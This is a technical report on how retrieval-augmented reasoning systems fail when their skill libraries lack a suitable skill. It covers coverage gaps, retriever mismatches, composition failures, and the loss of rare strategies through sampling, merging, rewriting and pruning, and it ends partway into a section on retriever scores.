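# Out-of-distribution failure in retrieval-augmented reasoning: problems the skill library does not cover

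## How a library of reasoning skills works and what it means for a problem to fall outside it

Retrieval-augmented reasoning helps a language model with a hard problem by adding written advice to its prompt. The advice comes from a skill library, a searchable collection of short texts that each describe how to solve one kind of problem. A language model usually writes these texts, drawing on problems that it or another model attempted earlier. For each new problem, a search program (the retriever) ranks the skills by their similarity to the problem, and the system places the top few in the prompt of the model that will attempt it (the solver). The method does not change the solver's parameters, so it also works with commercial models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface.

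The method developed from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages of text so that a model can answer factual questions. According to *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a public library of 216,938 skills, a skill comes ready to apply, whereas a model must work out for itself what to do with a retrieved passage.

Even a library of that size has gaps. Its skills come from a source corpus of solved or attempted problems, and a new problem is out-of-distribution if its kind is absent or very rare in that corpus. Coverage is the share of new problems for which the library holds a suitable skill. When the library has no suitable skill for a problem, a similarity search still returns the most similar one, and the solver may then start work with advice meant for a different problem.

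### From a solved problem to a prompt

*Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues), first presented in April 2026, describes a system of this type called TRS. Its main aim is to save money. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens (word fragments) of trial and error before they answer, and providers charge by the token. If an earlier run has already worked out how to solve a certain kind of problem, a later run should not have to work it out again.

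To build the library, a model first attempts source problems whose answers are known. A checker compares each result with the reference answer or, for programming problems, runs the code against test cases. A second, stronger model then receives the problem, the reference answer, the full reasoning trace, the model's answer and the verdict, and condenses them into a skill card. In one of the paper's examples, the model tries to solve an integral using integration by parts, then trigonometric identities, before it notices that a substitution works. The card includes the substitution but omits the earlier attempts.

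Every card has five fields. Trigger lists the signs that the skill applies, Do gives the procedure, Avoid lists tempting but wrong approaches, Check lists conditions to verify, and Risk covers edge cases. The summarising model also writes cards from failed attempts, recording the mistake and its correction. Zhao and colleagues discard any card that lacks a field or that copies constants, answers or whole programs from its source problem, since such a card would be useless for other problems.

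The summarising model also writes 10 to 20 keywords for each card. The system indexes each card by the text of its source problem plus these keywords. A search compares the new problem with these index entries, not with the recipes on the cards, so it can take a strategy into account only to the extent that the keywords name it.

TRS can search in two ways. One is BM25, a ranking formula that search engines have used for decades, which scores an entry by the words it shares with the query. Rare words count for more than common ones, repeats of the same word add less and less, and long entries are marked down because they contain more words. Suppose, with made-up counts, that "number" occurs in half of 93,000 entries and "domino" in 90 of them. Under the usual formula, a match on "number" has a weight of about 0.7 and a match on "domino" about 6.9, so a search for a problem about dominoes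 will mostly return entries about dominoes.

The alternative is an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so "cover the floor" and "tile the room" can match even though the only word they share is "the". The retriever treats each list as an arrow and ranks entries by how closely their arrows align with the query's. A hybrid search merges both rankings. Zhao and colleagues chose BM25 with one card for mathematics and a hybrid search with five cards for programming, though the choice of retriever changed accuracy by less than a point in their mathematics comparison.

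In the last step, injection, the system puts the retrieved cards before the new problem, along with an instruction to "ignore irrelevant or contradictory advice". Zhao and colleagues call this lightweight gating. The solver has to judge whether the cards fit the problem before solving it.

### What the cards did for four solvers

For mathematics, Zhao and colleagues built the library from 93,000 problems in the DeepMath-103K dataset and tested on 10,000 others from the same dataset. For programming, they built it from about 26,600 competition problems and tested on 1,000. Each solver worked once with cards and once without.

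| Solver | Maths accuracy, without → with cards | Maths tokens | Coding accuracy, without → with cards | Coding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 94.8% → 95.5% | −18.5% | 72.0% → 71.7% | −15.5% |
| Doubao Seed (1.8 Pro for maths, 2.0 Pro for coding) | 95.1% → 94.9% | −59.1% | 63.6% → 64.4% | −10.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% → 93.7% | −22.4% | 54.2% → 58.3% | +1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% → 61.4% | −20.6% | 22.0% → 24.4% | −33.9% |

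On mathematics the accuracy changes are small. With 10,000 problems, chance moves a score near 95 percent by about 0.2 points, so Doubao's loss means little and Gemini's gain is probably real but slight. The three stronger solvers could improve by only five or six points. GPT-4o-mini, which had far more room to improve, gained 1.8 points. The largest change in the table is GPT-OSS-120B's 4.1 points on programming, but that result comes from 1,000 problems, so chance moves each of the two scores by about 1.5 points.

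The token savings are larger but harder to attribute. For mathematics, Doubao's default prompt also set an explicit token budget, and GPT-OSS-120B's default prompt limited each reasoning step to five words, so some of the savings must come from those instructions. The programming runs had no such limits. In those runs, Doubao used 10.3 percent fewer tokens, though this was a newer version of the model, and GPT-OSS-120B used slightly more tokens than before.

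A bigger reservation is that the test problems come from the same collection as the source problems. He, Liang and colleagues (2025) built that collection, *DeepMath-103K*, mostly from Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer forum, and kept mainly hard problems. They removed problems that matched public benchmarks such as the AIME, an American school contest, but this does not prevent problems within the collection from closely resembling each other.

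Suppose that the split between source and test problems is random and that only three problems in the whole collection need a certain strategy. If one of the three lands in the test set, the chance that the other two also land there is about (10/103)², or 1 percent. In the other 99 percent of cases, the library's builders had at least one source problem that needed the strategy, though they may not have produced a usable card from it. Only strategies that occur once or twice in 103,000 problems have much chance of being new at test time. The table therefore shows how the library performs on problems similar to those it was built from.

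The unfamiliar part is also hard to pick out afterwards. In *OMEGA*, a benchmark of mathematical generalisation, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that large collections such as DeepMath mix so many topics and difficulty levels that one cannot isolate the skill behind a success or failure. Zhao and colleagues also tested their method outside the collection, on recent contest problems with a library from a separate contest archive, and the results were mixed.

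### A chessboard without two corners

Picture a library with many cards on counting domino tilings. A domino covers two adjacent squares, and a typical source problem asks in how many ways dominoes can cover a strip two squares high and n squares long. The strip must end either in one upright domino, which leaves a strip of length n − 1, or in two flat ones, which leave a strip of length n − 2. So the count for n is the sum of the two counts before it: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, up to 34 for a strip of length 8. A card from this problem might read:

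- Trigger: a board to cover with dominoes, and a question about the number of ways.
- Do: list how the last column can end, and write the count for length n in terms of shorter boards.
- Avoid: drawing the tilings one by one.
- Check: the two smallest cases, by hand.
- Risk: wrong starting values.

Now a new problem arrives. Someone removes two diagonally opposite corners from an 8×8 chessboard, which leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them?

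Thirty-one dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Every domino covers one black and one white square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the damaged board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

The library has no card on colouring arguments, but many of its cards mention dominoes, boards and covering, and one of those goes into the prompt. Its advice isn't wrong. A solver could apply a recurrence row by row and, without mistakes, get a count of zero. However, it would have to track up to 256 patterns of dominoes sticking out from one row into the next, and that bookkeeping would make the two-sentence proof harder to see.

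The example only stands in for problems whose central idea is just as simple but that no model has encountered. The puzzle itself dates from 1946, popular books have retold it many times, and current models solve it without help, even when given a misleading card.

### Four ways to fall outside a library

In the chessboard example, the library covers the subject but offers the wrong method. Other mismatches are possible, and they need different fixes.

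The simplest way for a problem to fall outside the library is for its whole domain to be missing. If the library held only calculus skills, no card would be related to the chessboard problem, and the top card would rank first only because of some accidental overlap, such as the word "square". Zhao and colleagues created this situation deliberately when they injected DeepMath cards into short text-classification tasks. Only skills from a new source corpus can fill this kind of gap.

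In the chessboard case, the library covers the domain but lacks the strategy. *SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports real instances of this gap in an agent that operates websites and builds its library from its own successes. On a copy of GitLab, a site where programmers share code, the agent seldom managed to create or copy a repository, so few skills for changing things entered the library. The six skills that the retriever returned most often were all for looking things up. When a task required creating a repository, copying one or inviting a new member, the retriever returned browsing skills with similarity scores of 0.33 to 0.44, out of a maximum of 1. The agent mostly ignored them. These skills were easy to recognise as irrelevant, but a card on domino tilings would be harder to rule out for a problem about dominoes.

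In *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues call a problem transformative when the familiar approach to its subject no longer works and a different one is needed. In their example, a model learns to count short words from a fixed stock of letters by going through the cases, and is then given a version with n letters, where the workable method is to overcount and subtract. They contrast this with exploratory problems, which are larger instances of a known type, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practice on an eight-sided one. A larger instance is not necessarily a gap in a skill library, since the library already has the right skill card, but the card's method can fail on problems larger than the one it came from.

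Sometimes the library contains the right strategy, but the search misses it because its index entry and the new problem use different terms. Say a colouring card does exist, but its source problem asked whether 1×2×4 bricks can fill a 6×6×6 box. The proof that they cannot colours the box in alternating blocks. The card's index entry contains "bricks", "box" and "pack", while the chessboard problem contains "dominoes", "corners" and "cover", so BM25 ranks the tiling cards first. Strictly speaking, the library covers this problem, but that does not help the solver.

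To measure how bad this can get, Sha and colleagues took 18 research skills from their library, each with specific facts such as a reagent dose or an instrument model, and wrote tasks that required those facts. All four solvers scored zero without skills. They scored zero again with the top three results of a keyword search, even though the needed skill was in the searched collection. The search matched only titles and returned items such as a guide to a software-monitoring tool. When Sha and colleagues put the right skill into the prompt by hand, scores rose to between 61 and 78 percent. This is an extreme case, with a crude search and tasks of pure recall, but it clearly separates failing to find a skill from failing to store it. Li and colleagues saw a milder case in which the library held a skill for setting the homepage address on a user's profile, but the retriever did not return it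 because the agent was still on a page that listed projects.

The remaining possibility is that the library holds the parts but not their combination. In a variant of the puzzle, the task is to find which pairs of squares can be removed so that dominoes still cover the rest of the board. Colouring rules out every pair of the same colour. Proving that every other pair works takes a separate idea, which is to draw a closed route that visits each square once. Removing two squares of opposite colours cuts this route into stretches of even length, which dominoes fill end to end. A library might hold a card for each idea, but a system that injects only one card supplies half the solution, and nothing on either card links it to the other. Sun and colleagues call problems like this compositional. When they trained models on the separate parts in 2025, the gains were limited on combined problems and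 little or none on transformative ones. Their distinction between types of problem is more useful here than the scores, because the models are now old and the training changed their parameters rather than their prompts.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that injecting both cards would be enough. Its experiments supply the solver with both skills and the order in which to apply them, so no search is involved. One pair of tasks shifts a string of digits to the left, which turns 26647378 into 66473782, and then swaps neighbouring digits to give 66747328. Each skill usually worked alone, but with both in one prompt, mean accuracy was at most 7.6 percent across the models tested. When the first skill's output went into a second, separate call, accuracy was between 88.2 and 100 percent.

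These skills were soft prompts, blocks of numbers that training tunes to steer a model, rather than written text, and the models had at most 7 billion parameters. *When Skills Fail to Compose* also tests written skills, with a procedure and two worked examples, on a second family of tasks that involve editing a record with a name and a total. The written skills did much better. On the largest model, 16 of 18 pairs that edited different fields came within ten points of the two-call result. In all six pairs where the order of the steps mattered, the skills still interfered with each other. The trouble with written skills therefore seems to lie in steps that depend on one another, which are common in mathematics.

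A skill can also match one part of a task when the library has nothing for the rest. Li and colleagues describe an agent that had to count a programmer's contributions between two dates. It used a skill that filtered by author but not by date, then scrolled through the list until it ran out of steps.

### When a library pays for itself

A system fails gracefully if, on problems with no suitable skill, it does no worse than the same solver with nothing injected (the no-skill baseline). A simple formula shows what that requires. Let c be coverage and r the chance that the retriever finds a suitable skill when the library has one. Let s be the chance that the system injects a suitable skill once retrieved, and q the chance that it injects an unsuitable one. TRS injects whatever it retrieves, so there s = q = 1; other systems have a gate, a rule or model that turns some skills away. Finally,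 let g be the average gain in accuracy from a suitable skill and h the average harm from an unsuitable one, both in percentage points against the no-skill baseline. Then

change in accuracy = c·r·s·g − (1 − c·r)·q·h

A suitable skill reaches the top of the ranking on a share c·r of problems. On all the rest something else does.

In an invented example, r = 0.65, s = q = 1, g = 12 and h = 4. With coverage of 0.6, c·r is 0.39 and the change is 0.39 × 12 − 0.61 × 4, or about +2.2 points. With coverage of 0.2, c·r is 0.13 and the change is 0.13 × 12 − 0.87 × 4, or about −1.9 points. The cards and solver are the same in both cases, so the different problems alone turn a useful gain into a loss.

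To find the break-even point without a gate, set c·r·g equal to (1 − c·r)·h and solve:

c·r = h/(g + h)

With these numbers, that is 4/16, or 0.25. For r = 0.65, the library therefore has to cover more than about 38% of the problems before it gives a net benefit, even though a suitable skill helps three times as much as an unsuitable one hurts.

An average gain can hide losses on uncovered problems. At coverage of 0.6, the covered problems gain 0.65 × 12 − 0.35 × 4, or 6.4 points, and the uncovered ones lose 4, which averages to the same +2.2 as before. For problems outside the library, c is zero and the formula reduces to −q·h, so neither the quality of the good cards nor the retriever's ability to find them affects the result. Graceful failure depends on keeping unsuitable skills out of the prompt or using a solver that they do not harm.

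An imperfect gate can still help. If it passes 90 percent of suitable skills and 30 percent of unsuitable ones, the 1.9-point loss at coverage of 0.2 becomes a gain of about 0.4 points, and the break-even value of c·r drops from 0.25 to 0.10.

The formula treats every skill as either suitable or not, although many are partly useful. It assumes one injected skill per problem, while a system that injects five may include one good card and four bad ones. It uses the same value of h for a plainly irrelevant card and a subtly wrong one, and it assumes that a gate's mistakes are independent of how much a skill would help or hurt on a given problem. It also leaves out cost, which TRS was built to reduce.

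The values of g and h depend on the problems as much as on the cards. Sha and colleagues first tested four solvers on general programming and data tasks, where their baseline scores were already 87 to 96 percent. Retrieved skills brought no real gain for any of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 87 to 83 percent over 1,979 tasks. Irrelevant skills of the same length lowered its score to 84 percent, so most of the drop came from the extra text rather than the particular advice. On such tasks g is close to zero, and wider coverage would not help. They then wrote small tasks around arbitrary rules, such as a made-up checksum, that only an accompanying skill spelled out. Every solver scored zero without that skill and between 72 and 100 percent with it. On these tasks g is very large, and h is zero because a solver that already fails every task cannot do worse. Sha and colleagues conclude that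 a skill helps only if the solver lacks the knowledge, the library holds it and the retriever finds it, which are the conditions that g, c and r represent.

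## How rare strategies are lost when a library is built and maintained

A library's coverage is largely settled before any new problem arrives. For the library to contain a strategy, the source corpus must include a problem that needs it, a model must solve that problem and describe the method, and the description must not be lost in later merging or deletion. A rare strategy may have only one chance at each step, far fewer than a common one.

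### Strategies missing from the source corpus

Suppose that a share p of all problems needs a certain strategy, and that the library's builders draw n source problems independently. Each draw misses the strategy with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n miss it is

P(missing) = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

| Share of problems that need the strategy | Chance it is missing from 7,616 source problems | Chance it is missing from 93,000 |
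|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 93% | 39% |

The two columns match the mathematics libraries that Zhao and colleagues built for TRS, one from a contest archive and one from DeepMath-103K. If a fraction p of problems need a strategy, a builder needs about 3/p source problems for a 95 percent chance of at least one example. For a strategy needed by one problem in 100,000, that is 300,000 source problems.

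Losing one rare strategy hardly matters, but there may be many. If 1,000 different strategies each serve one problem in 100,000, together they serve 1 percent of new problems. A corpus of 93,000 problems would miss about 390 of these strategies, and a corpus of 7,616 would miss about 930.

Assuming independent draws understates the chance of missing a rare strategy, because source problems often come in batches, such as the exercises at the end of a chapter. If every ten problems were variants of one another, 93,000 problems would amount to 9,300 independent draws, and the chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 strategy would rise from 0.01 to 39 percent. Also, p is the strategy's share in the source corpus. If new problems often need a strategy that the corpus never uses, p is 0 and a larger n does not help.

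Zhao and colleagues tested library size directly. They took 500 DeepMath questions and changed only the number of cards the retriever could search.

| Cards in the library | Doubao accuracy | GPT-OSS-120B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (no-skill baseline) | 92.8% | 90.6% |
| 2,500 | 91.2% | 85.2% |
| 10,000 | 91.8% | 89.2% |
| 30,000 | 90.6% | 87.4% |
| 60,000 | 92.2% | 90.8% |
| 93,000 | 92.6% | 91.2% |

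With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the dip at 30,000 cards may be due to chance, and so may the full library's 0.6-point lead over the baseline for GPT-OSS-120B. The 5.4 points that GPT-OSS-120B lost with the smallest library are less likely to be due to chance, and one would expect such a loss if a small library often returns a card that does not fit. Zhao and colleagues conclude that structured cards need a broad library, and GPT-OSS-120B's results with the smallest and full libraries support that.

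The test can't show much about any one rare strategy, however. A strategy needed for 1 in 10,000 problems would come up an average of 0.05 times in 500 questions. Most of the improvement from 2,500 to 93,000 cards probably comes from closer matches for fairly ordinary problems.

### Problems that no model solved

A source problem yields a working method only if some model solves it. For the programming library, Zhao and colleagues had two models attempt 26,641 source problems, and neither solved 6,699 of them, about a quarter. The unsolved problems yield failure notes, which describe a wrong approach or an overlooked edge case. The finished library has 42,564 cards, of which 6,451 are failure notes.

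A failure note is supposed to include a correction, but the model writing it may be unable to supply one. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the two models that had failed, wrote the programming cards, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about failed programs is limited to test results. Suppose a solver attempts the damaged chessboard by counting row by row and fails. A fair note would contain a warning against this method, but it would contain the colouring argument only if the model writing it had found that argument.

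If models solve only a share a of the problems that need a strategy, the earlier formula for the chance that the library ends up without a worked method becomes (1 − a·p)^n. For a 1-in-10,000 strategy and 26,641 source problems, that chance is 7 percent if the models solve all the relevant problems, 14 percent if they solve three quarters, and 51 percent if they solve one quarter. The last case may be closer to the truth for rare strategies, since models probably find unusual methods harder, but Zhao and colleagues did not sort the failures by method.

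Other systems learn mainly from failures and wait for a failure to repeat. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes, selects and retires its own skills. It writes a new skill only when at least three recent failures share a pattern, which keeps out skills based on a one-off failure. The experiments repeat the same 60 training tasks every round, so one task that keeps failing can supply all three failures. If each problem arrived only once, a strategy needed once or twice would never get a skill.

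### Twelve guidelines or 191

Once a library has many cards, there are good reasons to merge some of them. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, describe five tasks from which an agent learns the same lesson, how to page through a long list of results. If the retriever returns five skills, all five can be copies of that lesson, leaving out another that the task also needs. *More Skills, Worse Agents?* reports that agents pick the wrong skill more often as a library grows, but that the longer prompt itself has no clear effect. In *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark of agents that build their own libraries, the strongest libraries usually consisted of one or a few skills that the agent kept revising.

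Jayaram and colleagues at IBM built an open-source system called altk-evolve. They tested it on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps, such as email, payments and shopping, in which an agent completes tasks by writing Python code. After each practice task, the same model that runs the agent writes one to three short lessons about what to do differently. It then merges lessons into guidelines, which correspond to skills in this report.

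The first merging prompt called for a small set of highly relevant rules. It produced twelve guidelines from DeepSeek-V3.2's lessons, and they read well. With these guidelines in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 82.7 percent of 168 test tasks, compared with 79.8 percent with no guidelines.

Jayaram and colleagues then changed the rule so that the model could merge two lessons only if following one was equivalent to following the other. Any lesson the model overlooked was kept unchanged. This turned 290 lessons into 191 guidelines, 144 of which each came from a single lesson. With all 191 in the prompt, DeepSeek completed 89.3 percent of the tasks. That was a gain of 9.5 points, compared with 2.9 for the short list, a difference of eleven tasks.

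Jayaram and colleagues attribute the difference to the 144 single-lesson guidelines, but another of their results gives a closer estimate of what those guidelines add. With only the 47 guidelines that rested on two or more lessons, DeepSeek reached 85.7 percent. Adding the other 144 gained 3.6 points, or six tasks. Results for the same configuration can vary from run to run, and Jayaram and colleagues treat differences under about five tasks as noise, so the single-lesson guidelines probably help, but the size of the gain is uncertain. In a second experiment, which used IBM's own assistant with the model GLM-5.3-Flash, all 164 guidelines raised the completion rate from 87.8 to 93.2 percent, averaged over two runs, while the 29 with the most lessons behind them raised it only to 88.4.

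The counts also give a rough idea of what the library still lacked. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. Here that gives 144/290, or about one half. The estimate is crude, because several lessons can come from one task and the strict merging rule counts slightly different lessons as separate kinds. Still, it suggests that the agent had many more lessons to learn when practice ended. These lessons are rare only by the standard of 147 practice runs, so they are far more common than a strategy that one problem in 10,000 needs.

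Not every solver did best with all the guidelines. The weaker gpt-oss-120b completed 39.9 percent of the tasks without guidelines and 51.2 percent with all 199 of its own. Its best result, 55.4 percent over two runs, came when the system selected about 29 for each task. These were a core of guidelines with at least three lessons each, plus a few whose source tasks were most similar to the new one. That is seven more tasks than with the full set, but Jayaram and colleagues compared the settings on the test tasks themselves, which tends to overstate the best setting's score. Unlike storing only a few guidelines, selecting a few for each task keeps the rest available for later tasks.

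This kind of selection relies on information that merging can destroy. An early version of altk-evolve discarded the number of lessons behind each merged guideline and other details of its origin. A guideline that loses the link to its source task stays in the library, but a retriever that compares source tasks can no longer find it.

The number of lessons behind a guideline was also a poor sign of its quality. One guideline backed by many lessons was to keep requesting pages until a page held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app returned five items per page by default, so the agent stopped after five items and failed a task it had passed without guidelines. Jayaram and colleagues rewrote the guideline by hand so that the agent sets the limit itself and continues until a page comes back empty. A merging rule that favours frequent lessons would have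 kept the faulty guideline and discarded sound ones that had come up only once.

### What repeated rewriting does to a library

The IBM system merged its lessons after practice ended. Many agents instead revise their notes after every few tasks, so each version depends on the one before. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined this process in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using a test called ARC-AGI Stream.

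Its tasks are puzzles in which a program must turn one coloured grid into another, following a rule that the solver infers from examples. A generator builds each rule by combining a way of picking objects, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, with a change to make to them, such as recolouring or mirroring. Zhang, Lin and colleagues use six ways of picking objects, which they call families. Because they know every puzzle's family and correct solution, they can check whether the notes still cover all six.

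The main experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes, and gave it the correct solutions to summarise. When it summarised all 19 at once, it could then solve 18 of them with the notes in its prompt. When it updated the notes after each puzzle and went through the set ten times, it could solve only ten. The plotted accuracy is 52.6 percent, or ten of 19, so the failure rate is 47 percent. The abstract gives the failure rate as 54 percent, which is roughly the share of puzzles still solved.

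Over ten repetitions, accuracy averaged 70.0 percent with one-pass notes and 55.8 percent with streamed notes. Some of the fall from 100 percent may be due to chance, since the experiment began with puzzles the model had already solved, perhaps some of them by luck. This selection cannot explain the 14-point gap between the two methods, because both used the same puzzles and solutions.

A larger set of puzzles shows where performance fell. Zhang, Lin and colleagues chose 33 that GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of ten runs without notes. They measured the model's average accuracy and its pass@10, the share of puzzles it solved at least once in ten runs.

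| Notes | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one pass through the puzzles | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one pass, average accuracy had hardly changed, at 55.1 percent, but the model no longer solved 11 of the 33 puzzles in any of ten attempts. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because a puzzle the model solves half the time would go unsolved in all ten attempts only about once in a thousand. For the average to stay at 55.1 percent, the model must have averaged about 83 percent on the other 22 puzzles. The notes apparently helped it with most of the puzzles but kept it from solving the other third, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the average.

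The stored notes show some of the ways rare strategies can be lost. In one run, GPT-5.4 went through the 19 puzzles ten times and ended with a single note on how to find a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. In another, after 250 puzzles from all six families, it had two notes, both for puzzles about the most frequent shape, and none for the other five families. When the model had only the frame note and met a puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour, it wrote a program that looked for a frame and produced an empty grid. Without notes, it solved the same puzzle in eight lines of code.

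Some notes survived but lost details. An early version of a note about frames explained how to mirror the objects inside the frame. A later version kept the general outline but replaced this step with one for recolouring the objects, and the last version replaced that with one for shifting them. GPT-5-mini rewrote a note on a single puzzle 50 times and gradually changed "max size" to the maximum of an unspecified numeric attribute, so a solver could not tell from the final note what to measure.

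Other notes described strategies that did not exist. When GPT-5.4 received failed programs as well as successful ones, it treated a repeated coding mistake, which erased the leftmost cell of a row, as a deliberate rule for moving the strokes of letter-like shapes. Two of its final five notes described this rule and gave instructions for using it.

*SKILL-KD* (2026) documents a similar loss in skills for spreadsheets. One skill contained a working method for calculating bonuses across income tiers. A later edit fixed a different failure but weakened the calculation.

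Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update to find out which part of the process causes the damage. After 400 updates, they measured its accuracy on new puzzles from the same families.

| What the model may do with its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No notes at all | 38.6% |
| Rewrite them freely | 43.2% |
| Add notes only, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
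| Add notes only, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the correct programs themselves | 76.6% |

With 50 test puzzles, a single run's score varies by about seven points by chance, so the increase from 43.2 to 50.0 percent may not be real. The higher scores further down the table are better evidence that rewriting lowers accuracy and that deletion doesn't have to. Even the best notes scored lower than the original programs, which suggests that some information is lost when a model first summarises a solution. Accuracy with free rewriting was also higher, at 59.0 percent, when the model updated its notes after every 32 puzzles instead of every one.

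Stronger models had the same problem. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had full control over their notes and generous reasoning budgets, but all four improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its no-notes score, at 48 percent against 40 percent, while GPT-5.5 fell from 78 to 68 percent.

### A much smaller library that worked as well

*Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest argument for consolidation. Its system also replaces old notes with new summaries, but separates this work from note-taking. One model adds notes after each task and never edits them. Every eight or ten tasks, a second model reads the recent notes and older ones that the agent has used, consults records of the tasks they came from, and writes a shorter replacement set.

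Ye and colleagues trained the second model by reinforcement learning. The reward depends on how well an agent performs with the replacement notes, and on how much its performance drops when some of them are hidden at random. If hiding a note doesn't change the agent's performance, the note is probably redundant.

On ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks, the agent succeeded 41.1 percent of the time with 6,947 tokens of Auto-Dreamer's notes, while the best competing system reached 34.1 percent with 80,918 tokens. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, the scores were 60.2 and 58.4 percent, and Auto-Dreamer's notes were about a sixth the size. Good average results therefore do not require a large store. The contrast with *Useful Memories* may come from the training, less frequent updates or access to the original records, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

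On ALFWorld, too, average success rose while success on one of the six task families fell. In that family, the agent must find an object and examine it under a lamp, so it helps to know which desk has the lamp. The trained model replaced such details with general advice about examining objects. Training raised overall success from 59.2 to 60.2 percent, but success on the other five families rose from 60.9 to 65.8 percent. Since the overall figure weights all six families equally, success on the lamp tasks must have fallen from about 51 to about 32 percent.

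Lamp tasks make up a sixth of that average, so their losses were easy to find. Losing a strategy that only one task in 10,000 needs would not visibly change the average. The training reward has the same weakness. Hiding a note doesn't change the reward when none of the sampled tasks needs it, so a valuable but rarely needed note would look redundant.

### Retirement and the skill that nobody uses

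Systems also delete skills outright. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that without deletion, the library can keep growing, searches can return worse matches, the system can inject skills where none is needed, and performance can stall. It proposes the same remedy as *Ratchet*, which reports the same programming experiments at greater length.

In *Ratchet*, the system records whether the solver passes or fails each time it uses a skill. The skill's score is

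(successes − failures) / uses

The system retires a skill once it has at least 100 uses and a score of −0.10 or lower. It keeps at most 50 skills active, and if a new one would exceed that limit, it removes the lowest-scoring skill.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested the system with Claude Opus 4.7 on 100 short programming tasks that the model did not reliably solve, 40 of which they held back for evaluation. Over 100 rounds, its success rate on those 40 rose from about 26 to 58 percent, while a control without skills stayed level. The system wrote about 152 skills and retired 89. A harsher version, which retired any skill with a score of zero or less after only 20 uses, ended 1.9 percentage points below its starting level.

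They conclude that retirement is essential, but none of their eight variations turns it off. The variation with a harsh retirement rule shows that retiring skills too early does damage, but it doesn't measure how much the normal rule contributes. Removing the instructions on how to write a good skill cut the gain from 32.8 to 18.7 points, so those instructions account for a good part of the gain.

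The scoring rule also penalizes strategies for difficult problems, because it ignores how often the solver would succeed without the skill. A score of −0.10 always corresponds to a success rate of 45 percent. Suppose a solver manages 20 percent of some kind of problem alone and 40 percent with a skill. The skill doubles the solver's success rate, but the system retires it because it scores −0.20. Zhang, Cui and colleagues prove that performance cannot fall too far below the no-skill baseline, but the proof assumes that the score estimates the gain over that baseline.

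Rarely used skills also build up little evidence of whether they work. A skill that one problem in 1,000 needs would take about 100,000 problems to reach 100 uses. Until then, the ordinary retirement rule does not apply to it, but the limit of 50 has no such protection in the published description. If the skill works 60 percent of the time, there is a 16 percent chance that its first two uses both fail, which would give it the lowest possible score and put it first in line for removal. After 100 uses, a skill this good would score −0.10 or lower only about 0.2 percent of the time. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same objection to fixed limits and protects new skills until enough results have accumulated. *HyperSkill* (2026) likewise removes skills for poor results only if the retriever has returned them often enough to judge.

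Other rules remove skills for going unused. The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) deletes a skill that isn't selected for five rounds in a row. A skill needed in 1 percent of rounds has a 95 percent chance of going unused in any given five. The deletion rule may be reasonable there, because each library serves a single research task and starts empty. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), which describes a more general agent, also allows the removal of skills that stay unused over time. *Cortex* (2026), a system for coding agents, instead labels such a skill "unmeasured" and does not treat lack of use as a sign that it is obsolete.

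A scoring formula designed to limit the effect of lucky results can also work against rare skills. *SpatialCraft* (2026) divides a skill's total measured benefit over n tasks by n plus a constant, so that one lucky result cannot produce a high score. If the constant were 10, a skill that adds 0.5 to the reward on its only measured task would score 0.5/11, or about 0.05, while a skill that adds 0.1 on each of 90 tasks would score 9/100, or 0.09. When the library is full, the first skill would be removed before the second, although its measured benefit per task was five times as large.

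These rules suggest that pruning removes rare but useful skills, but none of the studies has tracked seldom-used skills and measured accuracy on the problems that needed them before and after deletion. The harsh version of *Ratchet* applied to all skills, however often the solver used them. The best result in favour of deletion, from *Useful Memories*, comes from a stream with only six families, none of which needs a strategy as rare as those in the table of sampling odds.

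Some systems make the loss reversible. *Ratchet* hides retired skills from the retriever but keeps them on file so they can return. The system in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management* can recreate a retired skill if the solver starts failing without it, unless the skill was removed as harmful. If a strategy is rarely needed, those failures may take a long time to appear.

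## What the retriever returns when nothing suitable is stored

If the library never contained a strategy, or a later edit removed it, the search still returns its top k skills rather than an error message or an empty result.

### Why a high score does not mean a good fit

A ranking depends only on the differences between scores. If every score dropped by 5, the order would stay the same and the system would inject the same cards. The order therefore shows which card is closest by the retriever's measure, but not whether it is close enough to help.

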